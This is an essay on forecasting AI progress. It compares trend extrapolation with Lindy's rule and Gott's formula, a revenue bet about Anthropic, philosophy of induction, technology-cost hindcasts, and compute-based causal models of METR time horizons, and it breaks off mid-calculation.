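Alexander's phrase "on average" fits Gott's formula only if it refers to the median. Under that formula, a seven-year-old trend has a median of seven years left, but the mean is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. If seven years were the mean, a Pareto distribution would have to fall off faster, and the chance of the trend ending within two years would be 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, rather than Alexander's 22%.

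Caves concludes that Gott's formula is the best choice when a phenomenon has no identifiable time scales, but that most human activities have them. He also says that watching something as it develops usually helps more than refining a prior judgment about it. AI progress has several obvious time scales, such as how long companies take to design a chip or build a power plant, so even people who cannot explain intelligence know something about the process.

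### When the trend began

Alexander gets his 22% by dating the current era of AI from 2019, a starting date he calls somewhat arbitrary. That makes the trend seven years old in May 2026 and its chance of ending within two years 2/(7 + 2). Other starting dates are just as easy to defend.

| Starting point | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of lasting 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|
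| 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest | 14 years | 12% | 58% |
| 2019, Alexander's date | 7 years | 22% | 41% |
| Early 2024, when METR's fastest trend line starts | 2.4 years | 45% | 19% |
| September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model | 1.7 years | 54% | 15% |

These numbers don't strictly contradict one another, because they describe different trends. Gains from reasoning training could run out in 2027 while neural networks keep improving by other means, as they have since 2012. But someone who wants a single probability for METR's horizon has to decide which trend the horizon belongs to. That choice determines the age to use in the formula, and it requires some view about what has been driving progress, even though Lindy's rule was supposed to make such a view unnecessary.

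Alexander says that the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape should be the time since it last changed. That suggests counting from a later date than he does, because METR's doubling time seems to have shortened in 2023 or 2024, although part of that may come from an uneven scale. Counting from early 2024 doubles his 22% figure.

A trend can also end by speeding up, as METR's did the last time it changed. So even if the chance that the trend ends within two years is 22% or 45%, the chance of a slowdown is lower.

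Another reason to doubt that observers arrive at random is that people started watching AI horizons closely when growth became striking. Similarly, Gott would not use his formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see it begin. It's hard to say which way this biases the forecast for AI, since striking growth might come early in a trend or near its steepest point.

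### The demand for an explanation

David Deutsch would object to estimating how long a trend will last without a "hard-to-vary" explanation for it. His objection came up in the comments on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Stefan Schubert had argued that benchmark and revenue trends now give even cautious people reason to take short timelines seriously. Yarrow Bouchard replied that extrapolating a trend without a causal explanation "is not empiricism! It is mysticism!"

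The argument behind the rhetoric is good. A forecaster who doesn't know what keeps a trend going can't know what would stop it, or notice when it is about to stop. Lindy's rule makes this worse, because a forecaster who follows it grows more confident every day the trend lasts and is therefore most confident just before it breaks.

Bouchard makes a similar point about Broadway. Someone who applies the rule to any show every day will predict on its closing day that it is only halfway through its run. But the same person's daily forecast, that the show has a one-half chance of at least doubling its current age, is still well calibrated over the whole run, because the show does double its age from any day in the first half and fails to from any day in the second. The rule can therefore be well calibrated without giving any warning of the end.

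Deutsch's standard also applies to people who predict a halt. Bouchard considers AGI "much less than 0.01% likely in the next decade" because of a list of unsolved research problems. This is the right kind of reason because it consists of proposed causes, and other people can test whether each problem is an obstacle. The lack of an explanation for continued progress would not, by itself, be evidence that progress will stop.

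### Three hundred times in three years

Schubert thought revenue made the most direct case, because it requires little theory about what AI can do. Bouchard tried to reduce this to absurdity by extrapolating Anthropic's annualized revenue, which grew 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026. At that rate it would reach $9 trillion in 2029 and $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, while the whole world produces about $111 trillion a year.

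For this to be possible, world output would have to grow more than 24-fold in six years. That requires growth of 70% a year, not the 54% Bouchard gives, compared with an average of 3.2% in the 2010s. Bouchard's second example is the sandwich chain Jersey Mike's, whose sales have grown by about 16% a year. Bouchard claims that they would exceed the present US economy in 30 years, but at that rate it would take about 60. Neither correction undermines the argument, because anything that keeps growing faster than the economy would eventually exceed it.

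The commenter JoshYou replied that nobody was extrapolating indefinitely. JoshYou reasoned that language models come closer to AGI as their revenue rises, so revenue of $10 trillion that was still growing quickly would be strong evidence of AGI. Another commenter applied Lindy's rule and expected Anthropic's growth to continue until about 2028, but not until 2050.

These replies deal with the quadrillions, but JoshYou's relies on a premise about causes, which the revenue chart can't support. Lindy's rule doesn't set a sensible limit. At 300-fold every three years, Anthropic's revenue would pass present world output in a little over four years, around August 2030. The rule gives a three-year-old trend a 41% chance of lasting that long. Anyone who knew the size of the world economy would reject that figure unless they also expected the economy to grow explosively. Bouchard compares it to driving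 100 metres towards a wall that is now ten metres away and expecting to drive another 100.

Bouchard also objected that the rule fails for stock prices. If it worked, an investor could buy the 100 stocks that had risen most over the past three years, hold them for three more and beat the market. Someone replied that buying recent winners does pay moderately well for a while. But stock prices are a poor comparison. Investors bid a price up today if they expect the company to grow, so growth that everyone expects is already in the price. No such mechanism holds down benchmark scores or time horizons. The stock example still shows, like the example of the dogs, that Lindy's rule is not a universal law.

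### The bet

Unlike Gott, Bouchard wanted to bet, and proposed that the other side would win $20 for a charity of its choice if Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $200 billion by 1 June 2027, about what one more year of the trend would produce. JoshYou accepted, provided that revenue of $50 billion in the second quarter of 2027 also counted, and estimated their own chance of winning at 60 to 70%. Under Lindy's rule, a three-year-old trend has a 75% chance of lasting another year. In late July the two were still working out the details of the bet.

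Annualized revenue here means revenue from the last 28 days multiplied by 13 (Evans, 2026), so it can change quickly. Evans gives $9 billion for the end of 2025, $30 billion for April and $47 billion for May. These figures come from Anthropic itself, but Willison (2026) argues that they are trustworthy because the company included them in its fundraising announcements, and lying to investors would be securities fraud.

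The forecasting company FutureSearch puts Anthropic's revenue at $65 billion for the end of July, $71 billion for the end of September and about $81 billion for the end of October. The last figure is doubtful, because FutureSearch says elsewhere that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus leaves it blank. If we start from $30 billion at the beginning of April, the three-year trend gives about $57 billion for July and $91 billion for October. Revenue was therefore ahead of the trend in summer and had fallen somewhat behind it by autumn.

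Bouchard now looks more likely to win. Reaching $200 billion from $81 billion in seven months would take growth of almost 14% a month, and growth from July to October was about 8% a month. FutureSearch's median forecast for May 2027 is $128 billion. JoshYou's extra condition is closer. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, up about 45% on the second, and three more quarters of growth at that rate would bring it to $51 billion. But growth had been 144% in the previous quarter, and the company expects it to slow further, according to FutureSearch's account of the prospectus.

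Even if Bouchard wins, the forecasts that Bouchard cited against the trend have done badly. They included a leaked Anthropic projection of $150 billion in revenue for 2029 and an investment firm's prediction of $200 billion for 2031. Anthropic could be close to $150 billion in 2027. Over this short period, people who knew the business well and reasoned about causes were further off than someone who just extended the trend line would have been.

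### Hume, Goodman and Norton

David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that no argument can establish that the future will resemble the past. Logic alone cannot establish it, because there is no contradiction in supposing that it won't. Arguing that the future will resemble the past because it always has so far assumes the conclusion.

Hume's argument about induction doesn't favour either side of the dispute about AI, because a forecaster with a causal account also assumes that the causes will go on working as they have. Deutsch accepts Hume's conclusion but, following Karl Popper, denies that science relies on induction. He thinks scientists guess at explanations and try to refute them. But several explanations of AI progress have survived so far, including some that imply a plateau by 2030, so a forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give each.

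Nelson Goodman raised a more practical difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), which is that even if the future resembles the past, it can't do so in every respect. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after the date will be blue. The evidence alone can't determine which description to use for predictions. Goodman answered that we rightly prefer words with a long history of use in predictions, such as "green".

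The rival descriptions are less contrived for AI. "Doubles every four months" and "doubles every four months until 2028, then levels off" fit the same measurements, and many technologies have followed the second pattern. Neither description has much of a history. Choosing a starting date raises the same problem, since GPT-5 belongs equally to a trend that began in 2012 and to one that began in 2024.

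John Norton's *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) is the most useful of the three here. Norton argues that whether an induction is good depends on facts about its subject, and that no general rule separates good inductions from bad ones. If some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, we may infer that all bismuth does, but we may not infer that all wax melts at 91 °C because some samples do. The two arguments have the same form, but samples of a chemical element are generally alike in such properties, while "wax" names many different mixtures.

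If Norton is right, whether extrapolation works depends on what is being extrapolated, just as whether one can generalize from a few samples depends on what they are samples of. Lindy's rule would hold for things whose lifetimes vary over many scales, but not for dogs, whose lifetimes vary much less. In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), he also argues that a probability cannot represent complete ignorance, because it already expresses a definite degree of belief. On Norton's view, as on Caves's, Alexander's 22% follows from an assumption about how long trends last, not from "true ignorance", as Alexander presents it.

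Norton asks for less than Deutsch does, because he thinks facts can justify an induction without adding up to an explanation. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from an 18-year cycle without knowing what caused it. For AI, relevant facts might include the chips that companies have already ordered and the many model sizes over which scaling laws have held. These facts make next year's progress more predictable, even though they don't explain why large networks become capable.

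Gott gives an example of how much such facts can narrow a prediction. When his first paper appeared, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days. Using only that number, Gott's formula gave a 95% confidence range of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. Data on the terms of earlier presidents narrowed the range to 72 to 4,295 days. Adding election dates, the two-term limit and the rates at which presidents die or resign narrowed it to 226 to 2,796 days, and Clinton served another 2,795. Gott regards his formula as a fallback for cases where no such data exist.

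### Short spans and long ones

The bare trend is fairly good evidence for the forecast of a 160-hour horizon by the end of 2028. If the frontier stood at about 40 hours in September 2026, as press reports suggest, and the horizon doubles every 110 days, it will reach 160 hours in a little over seven months. By Lindy's rule, the trend has a 96% chance of lasting that long if it began in 2012, 92% if it began in 2019 and 77% if it began with reasoning models. Even if the doubling time lengthened to fourteen months, the horizon would still reach 160 hours by the end of 2028.

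Over ten years, the same three starting dates give probabilities of 59%, 42% and 17%, so the answer depends mostly on which date is chosen. The time horizon also stops being a meaningful measure. Ten years of doubling every 110 days would extend a 40-hour horizon to tasks that would take one person about 200 million working years. METR could not time such tasks, and nobody has ever needed one done. Someone forecasting 2036 has to explain what will still be driving progress by then and which capabilities it will produce.

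## How well extrapolation has forecast technology

If Deutsch is right about trends, people who merely extend a line should forecast worse than people who understand what produces the trend. Researchers have tested this on the costs of technologies, for which long records exist. They use a method called hindcasting, in which they pick a past date, forecast from the data available then, and compare the forecast with what happened.

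### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, PVC and beer. Their model uses nothing except a technology's own cost record:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. For solar modules μ is −0.10, a fall of about 10% a year. The forecast for τ years ahead starts from the latest cost and adds τ times the estimated drift. Its expected squared error is

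K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first τ in the last bracket is there because shocks accumulate. The term τ²/m comes from getting the drift itself slightly wrong, a mistake that does more damage the further ahead one looks and less the longer the record is.

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. With a drift of −0.10, the forecast for 2023 is 0.82 × e⁻¹, or about $0.30. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes and estimated K at 0.15, so the bracket is 10 + 100/33 = 13.0 and the typical error in the logarithm of the price is 0.56. The forecast could therefore easily be too high or too low by a factor of 1.75. The table gives this factor for other spans, and for a forecaster who has only five yearly changes.

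| Forecast span | Typical error with 33 yearly changes | With 5 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | factor of 1.5 | factor of 2.0 |
| 10 years | factor of 1.8 | factor of 3.2 |
| 20 years | factor of 2.4 | factor of 8.3 |

The formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. In the data, good years tended to follow good years, and squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted. Farmer and Lafond's correction for this raises the ten-year factor for solar from 1.75 to about 2.1, for a range of roughly $0.15 to $0.62. With the correction, the model predicted the size of the errors well in 6,391 hindcasts up to twenty years ahead.

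But they had first dropped 13 of the 66 technologies because the costs of those 13 had not clearly fallen over the whole record. One of these was nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The test therefore measures how accurately one can forecast a technology that does go on improving. It provides much less evidence about the chance that a technology will go on improving, which is what people disagree about in the case of AI. Even the remaining 53 tended to progress slightly more slowly than forecast beyond about eleven years, though data that far ahead are sparse.

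They also found that technologies that improve faster do so more erratically. The cost of DNA sequencing had a drift of −0.84 and a K of 0.83, so a typical shock was about as large as a year's progress. At a doubling time of 129 days, METR's time horizon grows by 1.96 a year on the same logarithmic scale. That is more than twice as fast as anything in the sample, so the error margins for solar are probably too narrow for it.

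### Adding a cause to the formula

The best-known causal account of falling costs goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft. Wright's law says that cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles, usually because producers learn by making things. The rival, a generalized Moore's law, refers only to the calendar:

Moore: cost = B × e^(−a × t)

Wright: cost = B × x^(−w)

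where t is time, x is cumulative production, and B, a and w are constants.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas by using earlier data to forecast the later, already known costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, closely followed by Moore's, but forecast error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the ranking.

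Wright's law improved forecasts so little because production had grown exponentially in almost every case. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, and cumulative production grows by 40% a year, then it doubles about every two years and the cost falls by about 10% a year. Extrapolating that 10% annual decline gives the same forecast as Wright's law.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If growth drops to 10% a year, production takes over seven years to double, and Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by only 3% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 10%. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) concludes that Moore's law works just as well, and is more convenient, if nothing much is going to change. Only Wright's law can forecast the effect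 of a government doubling production, provided that production really does cause the fall in cost. In the paper's own test, the two formulas performed about equally well, even though Wright's law was given the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

Experts have often forecast technology less accurately than Wright's law or Moore's law. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past expert forecasts find many of them inaccurate and seriously overconfident. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts for six energy technologies against 2019 costs. The ranges from the two laws contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the laws' medians were closer to it. Nearly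 all the forecasts, including those from the laws, underestimated progress. The sample is small and covers one period, and much the same policies and markets drove all six technologies, a limitation that one of the researchers acknowledges in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

Experts do better when they are asked about the causes of falling costs and the numbers come from the historical record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's components are and how much customizing they need. The researchers then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for technologies of that kind. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs. The ranges were checked after the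 fact, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

### Damped trends

Statisticians have compared extrapolation methods on a much larger scale. In the forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis started, entrants predict the hidden final part of thousands of data series, such as company sales and population figures. In an early round with 1,001 series, methods that extended a straight trend typically overshot when forecasting far ahead.

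Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, proposed shrinking the trend a little more with every step into the future:

forecast for h steps ahead = ℓ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × b

Here ℓ is the current level, b is the current trend per step, and φ is a damping parameter between 0 and 1 that the method estimates from the data. If a company sells 100 units a year and the trend is 10 more each year, the undamped forecast for ten years ahead is 200. With φ at 0.9, the damped forecast is 159, and forecasts for later years never exceed 190.

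On the 1,001 series, damping reduced the average error from 24.8% to 21.7% at eighteen steps, but only from 8.7% to 8.3% at one step. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, explains the gain with an idea from the statistician R. G. Brown, who saw a series as a string of segments, each with its own slope. A trend may therefore end at any time, and on average it lasts φ/(1 − φ) steps, which is nine if φ is 0.9 and one if φ is 0.5. Noise also matters, because a slope estimated from erratic figures is partly due to chance.

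The same studies show that forecasters should not always expect a slowdown. Most yearly series that Gardner and McKenzie examined had a strong trend. Their method left about 80% of those undamped, and on yearly data it was no more accurate than a straight line. A commercial system that damped every series made forecasts well below the data whenever the trend was strong. Gardner, who has a stake in the method, says it is, on average, the most accurate single way to extrapolate. But he warns that it can forecast too little growth in series with strong trends, and METR's horizon is such a series.

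Damping is still a useful way to test the forecast of a 160-hour horizon by the end of 2028. The test starts from 40 hours in September 2026 and applies the formula to the logarithm of the horizon, in steps of 110 days. With φ at 0.9, the horizon reaches 160 hours in about nine months, compared with a little over seven without damping. For the forecast to fail, φ would have to be below about 0.68, which means the growth rate would have to fall by almost a third every 110 days, starting now.

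In the M forecasting competitions, sophisticated methods have not always beaten simple ones. According to INSEAD Knowledge, simple methods did well in the first three competitions, but sophisticated ones had a significant edge in the fourth, which used 100,000 time series. *The M4 Competition* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate entries combined several methods, most of them statistical. The University of Nicosia notes that none of the six pure machine-learning entries in that 2018 competition beat a simple combination used as a benchmark, but machine learning took the top places in the next competition two years later. Entrants in the first four competitions worked from past values without explanatory data, so the results help a forecaster choose an extrapolation method but don't show whether an account of the causes would have done better.

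### Four trends and their causes

Solar power is the standard example of a trend that continued longer than forecasters expected, and Alexander uses it in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed solar installations levelling off, but they kept growing. The agency calls these projections scenarios that follow from current policies, which partly excuses the error. But the main cause of the growth, the falling cost of solar modules, was already visible. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Cheaper modules pay for themselves in more places, and by Wright's law the extra production lowers their cost further. Anyone who took this causal account seriously therefore had more reason to expect growth than someone with only the chart. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that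 many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar and batteries.

The United Nations' fertility projections look similar on a chart. Birth rates in many countries fell steadily while the UN predicted that the fall would soon slow. Here the cause was much harder to know. Demographers can list reasons why people have fewer children, but no accepted theory predicts the level at which the decline stops. Alexander notes that the decline may have stopped last year in South Korea but continues in Colombia and Chile.

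Air speed stopped increasing. Alexander counts three or four generations of engine in the record, each of which improved until it reached its limits and was replaced by the next. No crewed jet has flown faster than the 3,530 km/h that a Lockheed SR-71 reached in 1976. Engineers could know the limits of each engine. Before the Second World War, for example, they understood that a propeller loses efficiency as its tips approach the speed of sound. Someone who concluded from this that aircraft would stop getting faster would have been wrong, despite understanding the physics, because jets arrived. The same reasoning about the engines of the 1970s gave the right forecast only because nobody paid for a faster successor, which was at best partly knowable in advance.

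Processor clock speeds are the clearest case of a trend whose end people predicted. Intel's fastest chips for personal computers went from 66 MHz in 1993 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, doubling about every two years. At that rate they would now run at over 10,000 GHz, but the fastest run at about 6 GHz. For decades, designers had lowered the voltage as transistors shrank, which kept the heat per square millimetre roughly constant. But very small transistors leak current, so designers could not keep lowering the voltage, and faster clocks then meant hotter chips. In 2001 Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that if the trend continued, a processor would soon give off as much heat for its area as a nuclear reactor. This argument was about the quantity people were extrapolating, and it included a number and an approximate date. It did not imply that chips would stop improving, and manufacturers kept adding transistors,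 which they used to put several processors on one chip.

### How futurists have scored

Forecasts of what technology will do for people are harder to grade than forecasts of cost. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu reviewed published predictions by well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and judged whether the ones whose dates had passed had come true. Most of the futurists did badly. Luu thought they tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential progress, to subjects they knew little about, and that the few people with good records knew their subjects in detail.

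Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, was more favourable the same year in the essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. It relied on an Arb Research study that rated predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for both accuracy and difficulty. Luu objected that the grading was too lenient. The two reviews cover different people, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but they show how much a score depends on how the grader treats vague predictions and whether easy predictions count as much as hard ones.

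*Technology Review*, MIT's magazine, publishes lists of coming breakthroughs, and *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges its record to be poor. The paper suggests that the magazine probably thinks new technology flows from new science. If so, the editors were misled by their causal account of technological progress. They might have done better by watching which electronic components were already improving rapidly.

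### Inside and outside views

People often describe the choice between forecasting from trends and forecasting from causes as a choice between the outside view and the inside view, terms that psychologists introduced in research on planning. Someone who takes the inside view of a project thinks through its steps and adds up the time they should take. Someone who takes the outside view ignores the details and looks at how long a reference class of similar projects took. The outside view is usually more accurate for project schedules, because people plan as if nothing will go wrong.

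In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, objects that the term “outside view” has come to cover far too much. He had heard people apply it to extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, deferring to surveys, correcting for a supposed bias by intuition, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appears on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. In the rest, people rely on the good reputation of reference-class forecasting without doing it. He would like people to name the method they are actually using.

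One reader replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that this is no reason to give up the words. Another still found it helpful to distinguish between reasoning based on patterns and reasoning based on mechanisms. Both points about vocabulary are reasonable, but Kokotajlo is right about the evidence. The hindcasts of technology costs support extrapolating a long, measured trend over a moderate span. They do not support the claim that fast AI progress is unlikely "on the outside view" because it would be strange.

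Even when real reference classes exist, forecasters have to choose among them. *The Outside View isn't magic*, a post from 2017, describes "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on the class that supports its view. For AI, one person picks information technologies, most of which improved exponentially for decades, and another picks earlier waves of excitement about AI, which ended in disappointment. The post recommends finding a model with enough variables and data that nobody needs to choose a class. It also acknowledges that Moore's law for chips held for decades without a clear cause, and takes the length of that record as a reason to believe there is one.

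### When knowing the cause has helped

Deutsch's demand holds up poorly as a general rule about forecasting. Over several years, when the drivers kept growing as before, extrapolating the trend alone has worked about as well as using a formula that includes a cause, and better than most experts' forecasts.

Causal accounts have improved forecasts when a driver of the trend was about to change, or when they put a number on a limit to the measured quantity itself, as with heat and clock speeds. They have mostly just added confidence when forecasters knew only that growth must end some day and concluded that the end was near. Optimists can make the opposite mistake by citing a mechanism for growth without checking how much more growth it can provide. The uncertainty in a causal model can also be easy to miss. *The structure of technological learning*, which studies machines that make hydrogen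 from water, finds that equally defensible versions of Wright's law give materially different costs even with the same learning rate.

For AI, the counterpart of Wright's cumulative production is the supply of training compute, data and research effort. As long as all of these grow at their usual rates, knowing about them will add little to a forecast for next year. But if one of them is likely to slow down before 2028 or 2030, extrapolating from past results won't account for the slowdown, and a forecaster who has measured how much each input contributes will forecast better.

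## Building a causal account from the inputs to progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a particularly simple causal account of AI progress in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their formula calculates the time horizon from compute instead of from the date, which METR's trend line uses.

### From compute to the time horizon

Their model needs four quantities. Y is METR's 50% time horizon, C is the compute that goes into training, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Forecasters call the product A × C effective compute, and in this model the time horizon depends on nothing else:

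Y = F(A × C)

At this point F can be any smooth function. A second equation, which comes from the economist Charles Jones's work on growth, describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Both β and λ are positive. More experimental compute brings faster progress, and β expresses how much harder new ideas become to find as the algorithms get better. This is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of A:

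growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If E stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage every year. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles down. When the top of the fraction grows faster than the bottom, A speeds up until the bottom catches up, and when it grows more slowly, A slows down. In the long run the two grow equally fast. Writing g for the yearly growth of a quantity's logarithm, that means β × g(A) = λ × g(E), or

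g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

The last step leads back to the horizon. Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon then grows at ε × (g(C) + g(A)). If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a company's research compute, both grow at the same rate g, and

g(Y) = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth as long as ε is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε is constant because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in their model could happen only if ε stayed the same. A constant ε makes F a power law, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

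They estimate ε at about 0.454 and use about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so the constant in front of g is 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, g is 1.39 and the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR originally found. If compute only doubles every year, g is 0.69 and the horizon takes 13.6 months to double.

### Splitting progress between compute and algorithms

We can estimate algorithmic progress from the same numbers. With ε at 0.454, a seven-month doubling time requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, better algorithms must supply the remaining factor of about 3.4. Whitfill and colleagues estimate this factor at 3.5 a year, using the models in METR's sample whose training compute is known. Their estimate agrees with one from 2024 that left out improvements made after a model's initial training. But their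 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for slightly more than half of this growth. In the model, halving compute growth halves progress, because researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate regardless, progress would slow by only about a quarter. The split between compute and algorithms describes past gains, so to predict the effect of a change, a forecaster also needs to know what the algorithmic gains depended on.

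### A check on two families of models

If the horizon follows a power law in training compute for a fixed algorithm, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute gives a straight line. Whitfill and colleagues looked for that line in two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, models of different sizes share nearly the same training methods. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores.

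Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to the resulting 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The trend levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same text, which made some of them use compute less efficiently than others. The researchers therefore replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have produced the same prediction error, according to a well-known scaling law, and the R² rose to 0.949.

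They call the result broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive. It comes from only two families, and some of the bend remains. They also point out that any other theory with a constant ε would pass the same test. Because the check compares models with the same algorithms, it tests only F and can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. The claim that halving compute growth halves horizon growth needs both F and that dependence.

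### What a slowdown would cost

To turn the model into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing at the 2029–30 rate after 2030, and that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute grows at nearly its old rate until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

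The 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. One-month tasks at 80% reliability arrive seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so more doublings remain when the slowdown begins and each starts to take longer. One-week tasks at 50% reliability slip by only about two years because fewer doublings remain.

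That last figure depends heavily on the power law. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let F bend away from the power law, which their data weakly support. The bent curve fits the 30 points a little better, with an R² of 0.972, and increases the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

The frontier has since moved faster than even the model's projection without a slowdown. A trend that doubles every seven months and reaches a time horizon of one month in 2029 would reach 40 hours no earlier than late 2027, but press reports put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours in September 2026. This casts doubt on the model's constant but doesn't refute its projected slowdown, which was still two years away. At METR's more recent doubling time of 129 days, a constant of 0.89 would require research compute to grow about ninefold a year. If compute grew more slowly than that, either something else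 was speeding up progress or METR's scale is uneven, as Fithian's reanalysis suggests.

The model offers a way to test the forecast of a 160-hour horizon by the end of 2028. If the horizon has been doubling every 110 days and compute growth halved at once, the doubling time would rise to 220 days. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would still reach 160 hours around the end of 2027.

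### Putting the researchers back in

In this model, Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume that compute limits progress and research labour does not. They note that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without additional compute, and they defend the assumption as plausible and convenient.

An appendix adds human researchers, L, by replacing E in the equation for algorithmic progress with

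E^(1−α) × L^α

where α is labour's share in producing research. For OpenAI they use an α of about 0.67 and a staff that grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because the staff grows so much more slowly than compute. With compute growing fourfold a year, the growing staff accounts for only about a seventh of the growth in the horizon.

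AI systems that do research could make research labour, L, grow much faster. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, then by the appendix's figures, total research labour, human and artificial, would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to keep the horizon on its old path. That growth would have to be sustained, because a single jump in labour speeds up progress only temporarily. The better algorithms it brings make the next improvement harder to find.

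The answer is very sensitive to α. Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) assumes that labour's share lies between 0.12 and 0.35. With a value in the middle of that range, and the other figures unchanged, research labour would have to grow more than 300-fold a year to make up for the same slowdown in compute. Whether AI researchers could compensate for scarce chips therefore depends on a number to which two causal accounts, published three months apart, give quite different values.

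Kwa's model also shows how a feedback from AI to research works. It has eight parameters, and its central quantity is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

research output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

Here C is the available compute, and α and ζ determine how much extra labour and compute contribute. Humans do only the tasks that AI can't, so if AI does 90% of the tasks, the labour available for each remaining task rises tenfold. With middling parameter values, α is about 0.21, so ten times the labour raises research output only about 1.6-fold. Greater output makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute, and f rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows.

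In the median simulation, AI does 99% of AI research work in 2032. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and calls his parameter values educated guesses. The result depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and on how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. By his assumptions, going from half of the tasks to 73% could take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. He would like to test the model on earlier years, but AI did so little of the work before 2025 that there is hardly any data to use.

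### A curve that reaches infinity

The best-known forecast with such a feedback accompanied AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The forecast predicted the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of a company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply.

One version started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes that would first double in 4.5 months. The forecasters then gave about 45% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to

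4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

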